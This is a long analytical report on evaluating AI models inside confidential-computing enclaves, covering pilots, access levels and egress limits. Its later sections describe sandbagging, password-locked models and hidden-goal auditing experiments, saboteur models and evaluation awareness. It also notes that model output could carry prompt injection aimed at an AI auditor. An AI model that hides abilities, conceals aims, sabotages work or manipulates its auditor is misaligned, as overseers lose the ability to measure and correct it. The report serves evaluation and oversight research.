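Beers and Toner (2025) make stronger claims about the same pilot in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*. They report that the evaluation took "under two hours" once the files were in the enclave. The run took about a minute, so this is true but gives a poor idea of the speed. They also write that the largest models will need significant engineering but that "the foundational research challenges have already been addressed". The pilot's organisers were less confident. They had not yet found a way to hide the model's architecture, and they warned that the timing of messages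 between GPUs in a large cluster could leak information about the model, which they listed as a problem that still needed research.

Beers and Toner are not complete outsiders, because they work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which OpenMined lists among PySyft's early funders and supporters in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. In the same post, OpenMined concedes that the 2024 pilot missed the central milestone of protecting two organisations' actual secrets.

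Beers and Toner also describe an earlier project in which OpenMined's approval process did produce a finding from private data. In 2023, the French video platform Dailymotion let outside researchers run approved code on records of what its algorithm recommended, and they found that it did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. The researchers had no secret dataset of their own to protect, so OpenMined could use a simpler setup with Dailymotion's data on a secure server.

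### What the Cambridge prototype measured

Schnabl and colleagues measured the computing overhead that the 2024 pilot had left aside. Their prototype ran a general-knowledge exam, a summarisation test and a test of toxic conversation. Because Amazon's enclaves had no GPU, the model produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed version on an ordinary GPU, so a 300-token answer would take nearly three minutes in the enclave and about a second and a half on the GPU.

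The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, based on the prices in the paper. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 21.7, but that ratio compares the GPU with an ordinary processor outside any enclave.

The enclave had little visible effect on the scores. The compressed model scored 51.4% on the exam inside the enclave, 52.6% outside it on the same number of processor cores, and 48.6% on a machine with twice as many cores. Schnabl and colleagues attribute these differences to random sampling of the model's output. An inspector could therefore treat the enclave's score as a fair measure of the compressed model, though not of the full one.

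These overheads are weak evidence of the overhead of a GPU enclave, which a developer would use for a large model. The organisers of the 2024 and 2026 pilots relied on the published figure of under 5% for GPU enclaves rather than measuring it themselves.

### The 2026 pilots on Gemini

Two more organisations joined the first of the 2026 pilots. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, acted as the evaluator. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, supplied prompts from a reserve set of its safety benchmark, AILuminate. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. In the second pilot, Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same Google model with its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

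Google streamed the model's weights into an enclave with a single H100, and PySyft managed the exchange of code and approvals. In the general design, only overall scores leave the enclave. In the first pilot, however, AVERI's staff evidently received the model's complete answers, because they decrypted the prompts and answers and did the grading themselves. This is reasonable when people have to judge what the model wrote, but it means that AVERI received much the same output as it would have through an API. The difference was that the enclave kept the prompts and answers from Google.

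Keeping test questions secret benefits whoever writes the test. Trask and colleagues cite work by Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that leaked questions inflate a model's score, and that the inflation grows with the amount of leakage and the size of the model. If the enclave worked as intended, MLCommons can reuse its reserve prompts on Google's next model.

Trask and colleagues publish no scores, prompt counts or running times for either pilot. The result they report is that the tests took place under these conditions. They again name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, but give no figure to compare with the 28 minutes from 2024, so it is unclear whether two years of development helped two organisations reach agreement any faster.

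#### Google's several roles

Google owned the model, hosted the enclave and verified the attestation, so AVERI had to trust Google about which software was running. The enclave still offered more protection than a promise to keep no logs, because Google could not simply read the encrypted memory of chips made by Intel and Nvidia.

The 2024 pilot separated these roles better, but it involved no secrets that needed protecting. A test of a commercial model on a neutral company's machine would be more convincing than either pilot.

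The pilot's participants also wrote the paper about it. Fifteen of the thirty authors are affiliated with Google, including Trask, who is also affiliated with OpenMined. The paper discloses the setup's weaknesses, and nothing in it suggests that they hid a failure. Still, outside evaluators often depend on the companies they assess. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they face an imbalance of power and potential conflicts of interest. It would help if people with no stake in the pilot repeated it.

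#### Is "double-blind" the right name?

Isaac and colleagues use "double-blind" to mean that the evaluator cannot see the weights and Google cannot see the prompts. In medical trials, the term means that neither the patients nor the doctors know who is receiving the real drug, so their expectations cannot distort the result. In the Gemini pilots, by contrast, the evaluators knew which model they were testing and Google knew that a test was under way.

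Isaac and colleagues compare the model to a student who must not see the exam questions in advance. The comparison explains why Google should not see the prompts, but gives no reason to hide the weights. Hiding the weights protects Google's property without making the test fairer, and it may prevent the evaluator from examining the model as closely as it would like. Beers and Toner call the same aim "mutual secrecy", and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* calls it "mutual privacy". These names are more accurate and do not imply the authority of a clinical trial.

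Google's claim to a "world's first" also depends on its exact wording. Trask and colleagues mention that MedPerf, an MLCommons project, had already evaluated encrypted medical-imaging models in the same Google Cloud product. The trial was new in combining a proprietary "frontier-class" model with another organisation's closed benchmark. "Frontier-class" is a generous description of Flash-Lite, which belongs to a 2025 series and so was hardly among the most advanced models of August 2026. *Gemini 2.5*, Google's technical report on the series, counts models of Flash size and below among the smaller ones, which learned partly by imitating a larger model.

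### The US agreement with OpenMined

In March 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed a research agreement with OpenMined. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two organizations will use OpenMined's PySyft software to study how to evaluate AI when the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential. The findings are meant to inform voluntary standards, including on how to measure AI's effect on workers' productivity. The announcement does not name a model to be tested or give a date.

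Agreements of this kind can be slow to produce results. CAISI, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), announced a separate agreement with Scale AI in February 2025. The agreement's first benchmark came out in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

NIST is also trying a more traditional way to keep test questions secret. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a programme, launched in July 2026, in which developers submit models for testing on datasets they cannot see. NIST provides the infrastructure and promises to keep the test data out of training, which seems to make it the trusted intermediary between the two sides. That may be acceptable to companies that already trust NIST, but an enclave would be more useful where the two sides cannot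 agree on an intermediary.

### What the pilots did not test

None of the pilots involved an uncooperative developer. Google volunteered its model, engineers and cloud, and in the OpenMined projects that Beers and Toner describe, the owner could refuse any question. Trask and colleagues do not describe any exercise in which someone tried to steal the weights, read the prompts or submit a doctored model. The pilots are therefore evidence that the procedure works between willing partners, but much weaker evidence that it would stop someone from cheating.

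The AILuminate prompts dealt with dangerous subjects, but they tested the model's behaviour more than its abilities. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* grades each response as "violating" or "non-violating". A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent passes, even if it could. The test could therefore miss an ability that would appear if someone later removed the model's safeguards.

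DualChem, the benchmark from Scale and the US centre, comes closer to measuring ability. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and Scale keeps them private. According to FedScoop, Scale tested roughly 30 models, and the best answered about 67% correctly. A private test like this would be well suited to an enclave.

The reports also don't describe any test of an agent, a model that uses tools such as a web browser or command line to carry out a multi-step task. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help test advanced models' hacking skills safely. They suggest that if a model tampered with its own weights or the test software, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. But an ordinary attestation report describes only the software at launch, so the enclave would have to keep checking itself throughout the test. Agents are also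 harder to evaluate in general. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that widening a test from a model to a system, and then to several agents, adds many more sources of variation to the result.

The largest models would not fit in the pilots' hardware. A model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up two terabytes, so the weights alone would fill 25 GPUs like the one in the Gemini pilots, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that GPU enclaves could not yet span several GPUs. Trask and colleagues name large confidential clusters as their next step, but these would raise the problem of leaks through message timing that the 2024 organisers identified.

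Finally, the evaluators in the pilots only exchanged text with the models. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that some high-stakes evaluations require direct access to the weights, for example to read a model's activations or alter them and see how its behaviour changes.

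## How deeply can an inspector probe a model inside an enclave without leaking it?

Because the weights are decrypted inside the enclave, an inspector's program could in principle examine or alter any part of the model. The risk to the developer comes from what leaves the enclave. A test score reveals little about how a model works, but a detailed record of its internal calculations could help a competitor rebuild parts of it. An inspector can therefore probe more deeply without leaking the model when more of the analysis runs inside the enclave and fewer details have to leave it.

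### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* sorts access to the model into black-box, grey-box and white-box levels, and grades information and time separately.

| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Query the model before release, read its written reasoning, try versions from different stages of training or without safety training, switch off safety filters | An evaluator who misuses a version without safeguards |
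| Grey-box | Also read the probabilities of possible next tokens and some activations, change how the model picks its words, fine-tune it on the evaluator's own data | Leaks of the architecture and of ways around the safeguards |
| White-box | Also read and change all activations and gradients, fine-tune with a custom loss function (the formula that training tries to minimise), test the safety filters separately | Reconstruction of some internal parameters, or even of weights |

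Even grey-box access can save an evaluator a lot of work. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only sample answers needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it, since 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. An evaluator who can read the token probabilities can multiply them to get the chance of that answer in a single pass, but only if they can specify its wording in advance.

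Developers can share information about training data, the deployed system's settings and tools, internal test results, and safety measures, but they may share very little. OpenAI once gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as adequate time for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had one week. Deeper access can make up for some of the lost time, because evaluators who can read probabilities need fewer samples, though they also need time to use the extra tools.

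According to the taxonomy, developers can provide grey-box access today. When the taxonomy was published in January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, asks for access to activations and for "steerable endpoints", which would let evaluators adjust a model's internal state so that it is less likely to act as though it is being tested. Apollo, which tests models for deception, expects that this work could be done in isolated environments but leaves the technical details to researchers.

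People also disagree about what the deepest level includes. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, borrow the taxonomy's levels but include full access to the weights in the top one. The taxonomy lists activations, gradients and fine-tuning at that level, but not a copy of the weights. An enclave could supply everything on the taxonomy's list, but handing over the weights would defeat its purpose.

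### The glass-box design

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a "de facto glass-box" system. It combines confidential computing hardware, a standard interface that exposes signals from inside the model without revealing its raw parameters, and a governed egress pipeline, which controls what may leave the system.

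Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a model recognises dangerous chemistry questions that it refuses to answer. The interface would pass the model's activations to the inspector's program, which would stay inside the enclave. The program could train a probe, a simple formula that computes a score s = w · a + b from an activation vector a. It would choose w and b so that dangerous questions score high and harmless ones score low. The inspector would learn something about the model's internal state from the probe's accuracy on new questions, which is the only result that would need to leave the enclave.

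A standard interface would also make approval easier, because the developer could vet a fixed set of operations once, and inspectors could then combine them without submitting unfamiliar code each time. But the interface needs careful design, because even a request for "layer 43" reveals that the model has at least 43 layers. It could avoid this by letting inspectors ask for a point halfway through the network.

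The paper also describes three deployment layouts that distribute trust differently, in the hope that more developers will accept at least one. The choice of layout matters because a developer would feel safest with the machine in its own building, where an inspector would trust it least. Whoever controls what leaves the machine could also block an unwelcome result.

According to the paper, the confidential-computing layer is ready for production, but the system's developers still have to build and test the instrumentation layer. The paper recommends a small pilot facility. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also reports broad academic agreement that secure infrastructure can support deeper access, but finds that what has been put in place falls short of what is possible.

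#### A trial of the instrumentation

Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has tried part of this approach. It ran GLM-5.1, an openly available model with about 744 billion weights, in an enclave spanning eight Nvidia H200 GPUs (McCann-Sayles and Verma, *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, 2026). It used vllm-lens, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that copies out a model's activations as each layer runs. Pour Demain's wider design also covers steering (changing activations to shift the model's behaviour), input gradients, and analysis of which specialised parts of the network handle each token.

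This is a clear advance on the single-GPU pilots, but the trial presumably used a compressed version of GLM-5.1. The model's weights would take up about 1.5 terabytes at two bytes each, and eight H200s have only about 1.1 terabytes of memory.

Confidential computing slowed the instrumented model by 33–38%, compared with 5–7% in ordinary use. Normally, the software records the hundreds of GPU instructions needed to produce one token, then replays the recording with a single command. A replay skips the code that copies out activations, so vllm-lens has to turn replay off. The main processor must then send each instruction separately across an encrypted link, and the encryption delays each one.

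These percentages understate the total slowdown, because they compare instrumented runs inside the enclave with instrumented runs outside it. In McCann-Sayles and Verma's detailed timings, which seem to come from a different model, an ordinary run outside the enclave took 0.445 seconds and an instrumented run inside took 2.168 seconds, almost five times as long. Most of the difference came from turning off the shortcut, which would slow the test on any machine. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning off the shortcut only for the layers under study.

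That speed seems tolerable for an inspection. The trial is weaker evidence about secrecy, because it used an open model, which has no secret weights to steal. The people reporting it also have a stake in the approach. McCann-Sayles and Verma write for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service. Alejandro Tlaie, who led Pour Demain's work, co-wrote the access taxonomy and an earlier paper arguing for deeper testing, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025).

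### How much can an egress limit protect?

The simplest egress rule is a cap on the number of bytes that may leave. Take again a model with a trillion 16-bit weights, which fill 2 × 10¹² bytes, or 2 terabytes. If at most 100 megabytes may leave per test, the largest share of the weights that one test can release is

10⁸ ÷ (2 × 10¹²) = 1/20,000

Even if a malicious program filled the whole allowance with weights, an inspector would need 20,000 tests to copy the model, or about 55 years at one test a day. A rougher copy, with 4 bits per weight, would take 5,000 tests. A cap per test is therefore useful only with a limit on the total across tests, which must cover all inspectors who might pool their results.

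#### Copying and imitation

The cap on output works against copying the weights because they have a fixed size and each byte of output can carry at most one byte of them. But a competitor may not need the weights, because it can train its own model to imitate a better model's answers. Google used this technique, called distillation, for its smaller Gemini 2.5 models.

Text takes up far less space than weights. At about four characters per token, 100 megabytes holds roughly 25 million tokens, or more than 80,000 answers of 300 tokens each. That is a tiny fraction of the model's size but a substantial set of training examples, especially if they focus on one valuable skill. Token probabilities would make each example more informative, because they show which other words the model could have produced. Hurel and colleagues therefore list "capability reconstruction" as a separate risk from "model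 theft".

The risk from imitation depends on whether the model is already on sale. Customers of a public model can collect its answers without an enclave, so an inspector who takes away ordinary text adds little to the risk. The risk is much greater for an unreleased model or one with its safeguards removed.

#### Small but valuable secrets

The same cap would be very restrictive for raw activations. Suppose the model has 60 layers, each producing 7,000 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, recording every layer takes 840 kilobytes per token, so inspectors would reach the cap after about 120 tokens, roughly one paragraph. Inspectors who want to study activations at scale will have to analyse them inside the enclave.

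Yet much smaller outputs can reveal part of the architecture. In a typical language model, the final layer multiplies a vector h of d numbers by a matrix W to produce a score for every word in the vocabulary. Every vector of scores has the form Wh, so these vectors contain at most d independent directions, however many an inspector collects. With slightly more than d vectors, and slightly more than d scores from each, the inspector can count the directions and learn d, the width of the model. If d is 7,000, this takes about 7,001² numbers, or 98 megabytes, which just fits within the cap.

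An inspector's program could also do the counting inside the enclave and release only the answer, "7,000", which fits in two bytes. An output cap tight enough to prevent this would also block useful results, so somebody has to check what the output means as well as how long it is.

Gradients carry a similar risk. For a single layer that computes y = Wx, the gradient of the i-th output with respect to the input is the i-th row of the weight matrix W. The weights of a deep network are much harder to recover because its gradients combine many layers, but a developer would still have good reason to keep raw gradients inside the enclave.

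Stricter rules on the form of the output can limit leaks. In the earlier Larkfield example, the number of useful answers to the 300 questions could take only 301 values, so it could carry at most log₂ 301, or about 8.2, bits. Rounding also removes decimal places in which a program could hide data. But these rules may also hide what the inspector is looking for. If Larkfield's model had answered just one question usefully, the enclave would have rounded the result to 0%, even if that answer was a workable recipe for a pathogen. A better rule would report the exact count and let a few vetted people read any answer that the grading program flags as dangerous.

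### Why richer tests are hard to run inside

#### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning needs far more memory than running a model. A common method needs about 16 bytes per weight, because it stores gradients and running averages as well as the weights. A trillion-weight model would need 16 terabytes, or 200 GPUs like the one in the Gemini pilots, compared with 25 just to hold the weights.

Low-rank adaptation needs fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. For a layer with 7,000 inputs and 7,000 outputs, a typical addition consists of two matrices of 7,000 × 16 numbers each. That makes 224,000 numbers, less than 0.5% of the layer's 49 million weights. The enclave can erase these additions after the test. It should not release them, because their values depend on the secret weights.

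Fine-tuning also increases the risk of misuse. An inspector could train a model to stop refusing and then ask it for real help with a cyberattack. A developer running its own API might notice such requests, but an enclave that hides the inspector's questions hides them too. If the inspector can take full answers out of the enclave, the developer has to trust the inspector about as much as before. Releasing only grades would remove most of this danger, but a program inside the enclave would then have to do the grading that AVERI's staff did by hand.

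#### Models that need many chips

The glass-box paper's positive assessment of today's hardware and the warning in *AViD Workshop 2026* about the largest models can both be right, because the hardware needed depends on the size of the model. Pour Demain's trial shows that one eight-GPU machine can handle a large compressed model, but our trillion-weight example would need at least two such machines just to hold its weights, and more for working memory. Each machine would need its own attestation, and data would have to travel between them over encrypted connections. Trask and colleagues also want the clusters they hope to build to run software that hides the model's architecture.

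#### Agents

An agent needs a harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and guides it through a task. In its guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI suggests that getting a system's best performance would ideally involve a harness tailored to each task and system. Inside an enclave, every adjustment to the harness changes code that both sides have already approved.

Many agent tasks also need a network, which conflicts with sealing the enclave. To test hacking skills, the two sides could put a simulated company network inside the enclave for the agent to attack. This would not work for tasks that depend on the live internet. For those, a gateway could pass only approved kinds of request, but limiting the number of bytes it passes would do little to make it safe, because a command that damages a real server may be only a few dozen characters long.

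#### Researchers who need to look

Exploratory research may be the hardest kind of testing to do in an enclave. A researcher often knows what to test next only after noticing something odd in a raw answer or a pattern of activations. Anthropic notes in a paper on confidential inference that enclaves disable debugging features such as breakpoints and traces, which programmers use to pause a program and follow what it does. This restriction stops operators from spying, but it also keeps researchers from exploring the model.

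Each new idea also requires new code, which must be approved. Rounds in the 2024 pilot took about half an hour with everyone online at once, so a team working at that pace could complete about 16 in an eight-hour day. If the developer's security staff took a day to review each program, the one-week window given to evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would allow about five rounds. Researchers could develop their methods on an open model first and take only finished tests into the enclave, but they would still miss oddities that exist only in the secret model.

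Another option is to send assessors to work at the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes this approach as underdeveloped and notes that most third-party evaluations have not included access to developers' live internal systems. An embedded assessor could follow a hunch without waiting for a new program to pass review. But the developer could probably see the assessor's work, so the test questions would be less secret. It seems sensible to have embedded assessors explore the model and a separate team run unpublished questions in an enclave.

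### An AI auditor inside the enclave

A more ambitious proposal is to have an AI system explore the model. The developer and the inspector would choose an auditor model that both can examine, such as an open one. They would agree on its instructions and load it into the enclave beside the model under test. The auditor could read raw answers and activations, follow up on anything suspicious, and release only a verdict. *AViD Workshop 2026* treats confidential analysis by AI as a question for future research.

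This arrangement is appealing because the auditor could see everything while the inspector takes away almost nothing. A yes-or-no verdict carries one bit, so even 1,000 verdicts would total only 125 bytes. That is too little to copy the weights and provides very little material for imitating the model. The developer and the inspector would still have to agree on the questions, since a single bit could reveal whether the developer uses a particular secret training method.

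But the inspector would then depend on the auditor's judgement, which attestation would not verify. The auditor might be easy to fool, because it has to read text produced by the model under test. That text could contain instructions to ignore a dangerous answer, a trick known as prompt injection. A developer with its own copy of an open auditor could try different wordings until one worked, then train its model to use it. The enclave could reduce this risk by choosing at random from several auditors, so that an attack that fooled only one of five would work one time in five.

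False alarms are easier to deal with than missed dangers. A developer that thinks the auditor wrongly flagged its model has good reason to appeal, and can supply more context or let vetted people read the disputed answer. When the auditor misses something, nobody outside the enclave sees the evidence, and the developer has no reason to complain. An AI auditor therefore seems most useful for narrow jobs such as grading answers, where people can check its grades on public questions beforehand.

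Before relying on an auditor for open-ended exploration, the two sides could test it on models in which they had hidden dangerous abilities. If it found the hidden ability in all 50 models tested, its true miss rate could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence. This limit would apply only to abilities similar to the hidden ones.

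## Would deeper access reveal a capability that the submitted model hides?

Deeper access would probably reveal some hidden capabilities, mainly because it would let an inspector train the model as well as question it. In published experiments, a little extra training brought out abilities that prompting had missed. Reading the model's activations gave useful hints but also many false alarms. None of these methods reliably separated models hiding an ability from models that lacked it. In nearly every case, the inspectors were also looking for something that other researchers had planted.

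### What a low score can mean

A test score sets a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that fails to write a working cyberattack during a test may still be able to write one. The bound holds only if the test is well made, because lucky guesses and leaked questions can inflate the score.

An inspector can get the same wrong answers from a model for three different reasons. The model may lack the ability being tested. It may be sandbagging, which means underperforming deliberately, whether by its own doing or its developer's. Or the inspector may have done a poor job of elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training.

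A dishonest developer could train a model to fail dangerous-capability tests, but Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, point out that an honest developer could produce such a model by accident. The developer might try to erase dangerous knowledge with a method that only suppresses it. Or it might train a model to stop openly refusing requests, and the model might learn to give poor answers instead. A future model might also fail the tests deliberately, without its developer intending it.

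*Propensities Please* (2026) explains why sandbagging is hard to detect. Sandbagging is a gap between ability and performance, so measuring it requires knowing the ability, which the inspector is trying to find out.

Fairly modest access can narrow down the explanations for a low score. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that a model's written reasoning can help evaluators distinguish a refusal or apparent underperformance from a real limit. Testing a version of the model without refusals removes one common explanation. Neither helps much if the model reasons honestly towards a wrong answer because training has made it unable to reach the right one.

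### Why more samples may not be enough

Suppose a dangerous ability shows up on a fraction p of independent attempts. The chance of missing it n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. An inspector who wants a 95% chance of seeing it at least once needs this to be 5%, so

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

In the earlier example, where p is 1/1,000, n is 2,995. If p is 1/1,000,000, n is about 3 million. At 300 tokens per answer, that is about 900 million tokens, and a person or a program has to grade the answers.

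By the same formula, an inspector who sees no sign of the ability in n attempts can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. If Larkfield's model had answered none of the institute's 300 questions usefully, the institute could have concluded only that p was below about 1%. A test of that size would almost certainly miss an ability that appears once in 100,000 attempts, but the ability would appear about ten times a day in a service that received a million relevant requests daily.

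All this assumes that the inspector's attempts resemble those that bring out the ability. A secret trigger, such as a password that unlocks the ability, breaks that assumption. A password of eight tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁴⁰ possibilities. An inspector trying passwords at random would need about 3 × 10⁴⁰ attempts, while someone who knows the password needs one. Even a simple trigger can stay hidden for a long time if nobody thinks to try it.

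Reading token probabilities doesn't solve this problem, because without the password the model may give the hidden answer a probability close to zero. An inspector needs a way to elicit the ability without the password.

### The UK's sandbagging game

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a contest to test whether inspectors could detect models that hide a capability. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged, meaning they performed worse than they could unless the prompt contained a password. The organisers could use the password to confirm that the ability was still there, because a sandbagging model had to score at least ten percentage points higher with it on at least one task. The other three models were harmless, though two had distracting quirks, such as overusing double negatives or switching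 languages while reasoning.

A blue team of similar size had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tasks. The tasks included science questions, coding, tic-tac-toe and hacking challenges. The team had the weights of all five models and could compare the models with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model it knew to be honest. In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

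| Model | What it was | Blue team's confidence that it was sandbagging, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, with quirks | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, with quirks | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Calling every model harmless would have been right for three. The team's first report even named Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. The team's percentages probably overstate its confidence, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagging model and at most 50% for a harmless one.

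#### Prompts and transcripts

The red team had trained Cedar and Oak to imitate a weaker model, so most of their mistakes looked genuine. The blue team expected that a model hiding a capability would improve more than an honest one with a better prompt. But Cedar improved less than Yew and the honest comparison model, and some harmless models improved after prompts unrelated to the task.

Looking for suspicious mistakes also misled the team. An AI agent that read the transcripts flagged Baobab as sandbagging, partly because its accuracy, 49.9%, was so close to 50%. The team suspected Yew because it seemed weak for its size, but Yew was a copy of the honest comparison model with extra layers that did nothing.

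#### Probes on activations

The team also applied probes to the models' activations. It trained the probes on true and false statements that the model made while playing an honest or dishonest character, hoping the probes would detect deception in general. Cedar's deception scores were clearly raised across many tasks, and no other model showed the same pattern.

But Baobab's double negatives also set the probe off, and the probes on Oak did not work. The blue team had good evidence against Cedar in the first phase but did not trust it enough to use it, which is understandable because they had no way to tell the correct alarm from the false ones.

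#### Fine-tuning

Training worked much better. For each task, the blue team repeatedly trained the model under test on a single transcript of a stronger model solving a problem. Cedar's scores rose above the level that its password unlocked, although nobody on the team knew the password. The team ran out of time before trying this on the hacking tasks. Later tests showed that the training would have raised Oak's score on those tasks by about 35 points, which Taylor and colleagues believe would have exposed Oak.

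Oak's score rose by more than the 13 points that the password unlocked, so the training seems to have taught the model something as well as revealing what it knew. Baobab gained ten points on the science questions even though it was hiding nothing.

Whether the model hid a dangerous ability or learned it quickly matters less for safety than for blame. If one worked example is enough to produce the ability, anyone who obtains the weights can produce it too. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, developers concentrate on removing underperformance with this kind of training. A regulator that wants to punish a developer for cheating would still need to detect it.

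Suppose the institute trains Larkfield's model on one worked answer and the model's score rises from 7% to 40%, while an honest comparison model given the same training rises from 7% to 17%. Only these scores need to leave the enclave. The institute can then treat Larkfield's model as able to answer 40% of the questions. The much larger gain is also grounds for suspecting that the model was hiding this capability, but it isn't proof.

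#### What training could still miss

An inspector has to guess which ability a model is hiding and have a correct example of it to train on. Oak was sandbagging only on hacking, and training it on other tasks did not change its hacking score. Training Cedar on one science question raised its hacking score by 17 points, but Cedar was sandbagging broadly. Training both models to stop refusing harmful requests did not help.

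For open-ended work such as scientific research, the inspector may have no correct examples to train the model on. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better attempts, needs only a way to judge them. But if the model never makes a good attempt, the inspector has nothing to reward. A scheming model might also perform well whenever it thought it was in training and keep failing elsewhere.

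Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for reasons of their own. On the other hand, the red team trained Cedar and Oak directly to underperform, so they had no need to reason about when to fail. A model that did need to might reveal its intent in its written reasoning. The rules also barred the red team from training its models to defeat tools that read activations, a restriction that a cheating developer could ignore. The experiment used only ten models, including those from an easier practice game, and a single blue team, so it cannot give a reliable detection rate.

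### Searches for hidden aims and habits

Other experiments have looked for hidden behaviour rather than hidden capabilities. A model's habit of flattering people will eventually show in ordinary conversation, but a locked capability may never appear. These experiments are therefore better evidence of how well the tools work than of the chance of finding a hidden capability.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an aim and conceal it. The aim was reward hacking, or earning a high score in training without doing what the developer wanted. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

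Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a repeat of this contest with AI agents as the auditors. A single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. The researchers had also used this contest to develop the agents, so these rates may overstate how well the agents would do on a new model.

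Interpretability tools, which help people make sense of activations, were key to the agents' success, and so was a tool for searching the training data. Training data can also make it easier to believe that a model really lacks a capability, for example when the model scores badly on questions about a technique and its training data contains nothing on the subject. But this works only if the developer hands over all the data, and a model may still work out a method from related material.

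#### Fifty-six planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues tested the tools on a larger scale. They planted 14 behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, in 56 models and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and could make ten guesses. It found the behaviour 35.5% of the time with only an ordinary chat interface, and 58% of the time with the most successful tool, which used a second model to write many varied texts for the target to continue.

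That tool needs only black-box access. Tools that read or changed activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but made the agent slightly worse on models with tougher training against confession. In one case, a tool that breaks activations down into labelled features helped the agent find a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 in 16. With each of two black-box tools, the agent found the bias in 15 of 16 runs.

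Another black-box trick is to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. One model had learned to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When it wrote as the user, it often invented users who worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to the hidden behavior. In the sandbagging game, the trick was unreliable.

The agent did worst on models that learned their behaviour from example conversations and then went through the tougher training. Its average success rate on these was 22.2%, and no tool raised it more than 2.1 percentage points above the rate with chat alone.

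These rates give some idea of what a clean audit is worth. Suppose an inspector starts with a 10% suspicion that a model hides something, and uses an audit that catches 22% of such models and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the suspicion should fall to

(0.1 × 0.78) ÷ (0.1 × 0.78 + 0.9) ≈ 8%

If the audit caught 87%, roughly the rate of the most successful tool on the easiest models, the suspicion would fall to about 1.5%. But the inspector doesn't know which group the submitted model resembles.

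#### A saboteur that did not hide

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report a more successful audit at Anthropic. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher working with an automated auditor identified all five correctly within two hours. However, the sabotage models had not been trained to hide, and one model's reasoning referred to its "hidden goal".

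The automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, but its reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but averaging scores over thousands of conversations obscured them. The researcher found them by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. An enclave that released only averages would have missed two saboteurs that were not trying to hide. Letting a few vetted people read the flagged transcripts would guard against this.

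### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. An enclave can keep the questions from the developer, but the model still receives them and may recognize them as a test. A sealed environment with no internet and an artificial task could make the test easier to recognize.

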